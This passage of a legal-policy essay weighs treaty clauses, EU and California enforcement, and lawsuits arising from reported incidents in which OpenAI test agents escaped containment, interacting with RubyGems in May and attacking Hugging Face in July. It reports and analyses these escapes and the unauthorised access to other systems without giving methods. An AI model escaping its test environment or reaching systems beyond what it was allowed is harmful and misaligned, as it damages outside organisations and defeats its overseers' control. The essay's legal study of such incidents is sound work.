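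The Commission told Soares that a provider's duties run from the start of a model's large training run until the model is retired. A Commission official quoted by Punto Informatico gave a narrower answer, saying that the Commission will not apply the rules during testing but that they become applicable if a model leaves the test environment and affects the EU market. The official said this had happened with Hugging Face.

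The official's version is hard to defend as a rule about prevention, because a developer would have no enforceable duty to contain a model until containment had failed. Two companies could run equally careless tests, and only the one whose containment failed would have broken the law. The wider reading makes more sense, but it is harder to reconcile with an exemption that expressly mentions testing. Timing is also a problem, because OpenAI's duties as a provider already applied in July, but the Commission's power to fine did not begin until August.

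California law also gave OpenAI duties. On 16 November 2026 the state's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued the company for public nuisance and unfair competition. According to The Vanguard USA's *California AG Rob Bonta Sues OpenAI Over AI Agent Attacks*, he alleges that OpenAI told the public its tests were strictly controlled while it "ignored or missed" signs that agents had escaped. OpenAI replied that the suit singles it out over a problem that every major developer has found. No court has yet ruled on the allegations.

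#### Whether anyone intended it

An AI agent is not a legal person, so no court could convict it or attribute its aims to OpenAI the way it might attribute a manager's. Under a test like the one in Article 46C of the Malabo Protocol, a prosecutor would have to show that the attack on Hugging Face was company policy. OpenAI's policy was apparently to test its models in a closed environment, so an intention to attack would be very hard to prove.

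Whether OpenAI acted knowingly is less clear. If it ignored signs that its agents had escaped, someone at the company knew of those signs, but if it missed them, it was at most negligent. Soares reports that OpenAI's models had also escaped a test in May and interacted with RubyGems, a service that distributes software. If the company understood by July what had happened in May, it could foresee another escape.

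The difference matters in a separate lawsuit against OpenAI by Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology (LASST), an American non-profit organisation. Bot Mutiny's *Nonprofit Sues OpenAI Over Agents' Hugging Face Breach* (2026) explains that LASST relies on a Californian statute against accessing computers "knowingly and without permission". Another Californian law, in force since January 2026, prevents a developer from arguing in its defence that its AI caused the harm autonomously, but LASST would still have to show that OpenAI acted knowingly. OpenAI calls the suit "completely without merit".

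This is a reason to write a treaty duty to take precautions. Engineers can use records to judge whether OpenAI took reasonable measures to contain its agents, without anyone having to decide what the company intended.

#### Which body could act

No international court could hear a case against OpenAI, but the European Commission's AI Office could question the company. *EU in talks with OpenAI, Anthropic after rogue AI agent hacks*, in The Indian Express, reports that OpenAI and Anthropic, whose models had entered three organisations' systems during tests, briefed the Commission before their incidents became public. They also supplied documents voluntarily. The Office found these insufficient and sent formal requests, according to a Euronews report cited in Constantin (2026), *‘AI must remain under human direction’*.

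On 6 November the Commission sent both companies further questions, including how many incidents had occurred, which models had caused them and what the companies had changed since, according to DN's *Bruxelas quer mais explicações da OpenAI e da Anthropic*. Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible, told reporters that companies sometimes do not know what their own agents are doing. ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026) reports that the Commission had learned of some cases from the press. The Commission could still open investigations, but almost four months after the attack it did not know how many incidents there had been.

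California had similar trouble. Its complaint accuses OpenAI of answering subpoenas with little more than public information, blog posts and redacted messages. OpenAI says it has been open about the incident, and it published a technical report and an independent one.

Hugging Face itself did not sue. Playtech's *OpenAI este dată în judecată după atacul asupra Hugging Face* reports that Hugging Face's chief executive said the company lacked the time and resources for a legal fight, and that he asked OpenAI for $100 million worth of computing power. LASST was not a victim of the attack, so it claims harm from the staff time it spent explaining the incident to regulators and the public.

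#### The three clauses applied

If the United States had joined the treaty, OpenAI would have owed Hugging Face a duty under the tribunal clause, and Hugging Face could have claimed compensation without proving intent. But a company unwilling to sue in San Francisco would have been unlikely to sue before an international court. Another state could have brought the claim instead, though this would have caused a dispute with the United States.

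Under the licensing clause, the result would have depended almost entirely on an American authority, which would have set the conditions for the test and could have suspended OpenAI's licence as soon as it learned of the escape. If the authority had done nothing, the United States would have been in breach, and a committee would have reported the breach.

The regulator clause fits the incident best. An inspector could have examined the test environment after the escape in May without a complaint from Hugging Face. In July the Authority could have stopped further tests and taken the records that the AI Office and California were still trying to obtain in November. But it could not have acted in time if OpenAI had not yet noticed the escapes or had not reported them.

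If the United States had not joined the treaty, the licensing clause would not have applied to OpenAI. The tribunal could have heard only claims about harm in a state party, and would have had to collect any money from OpenAI's assets and income there. The Authority could have fined OpenAI and closed the members' markets to it, but could not have entered a laboratory in California without the company's permission.
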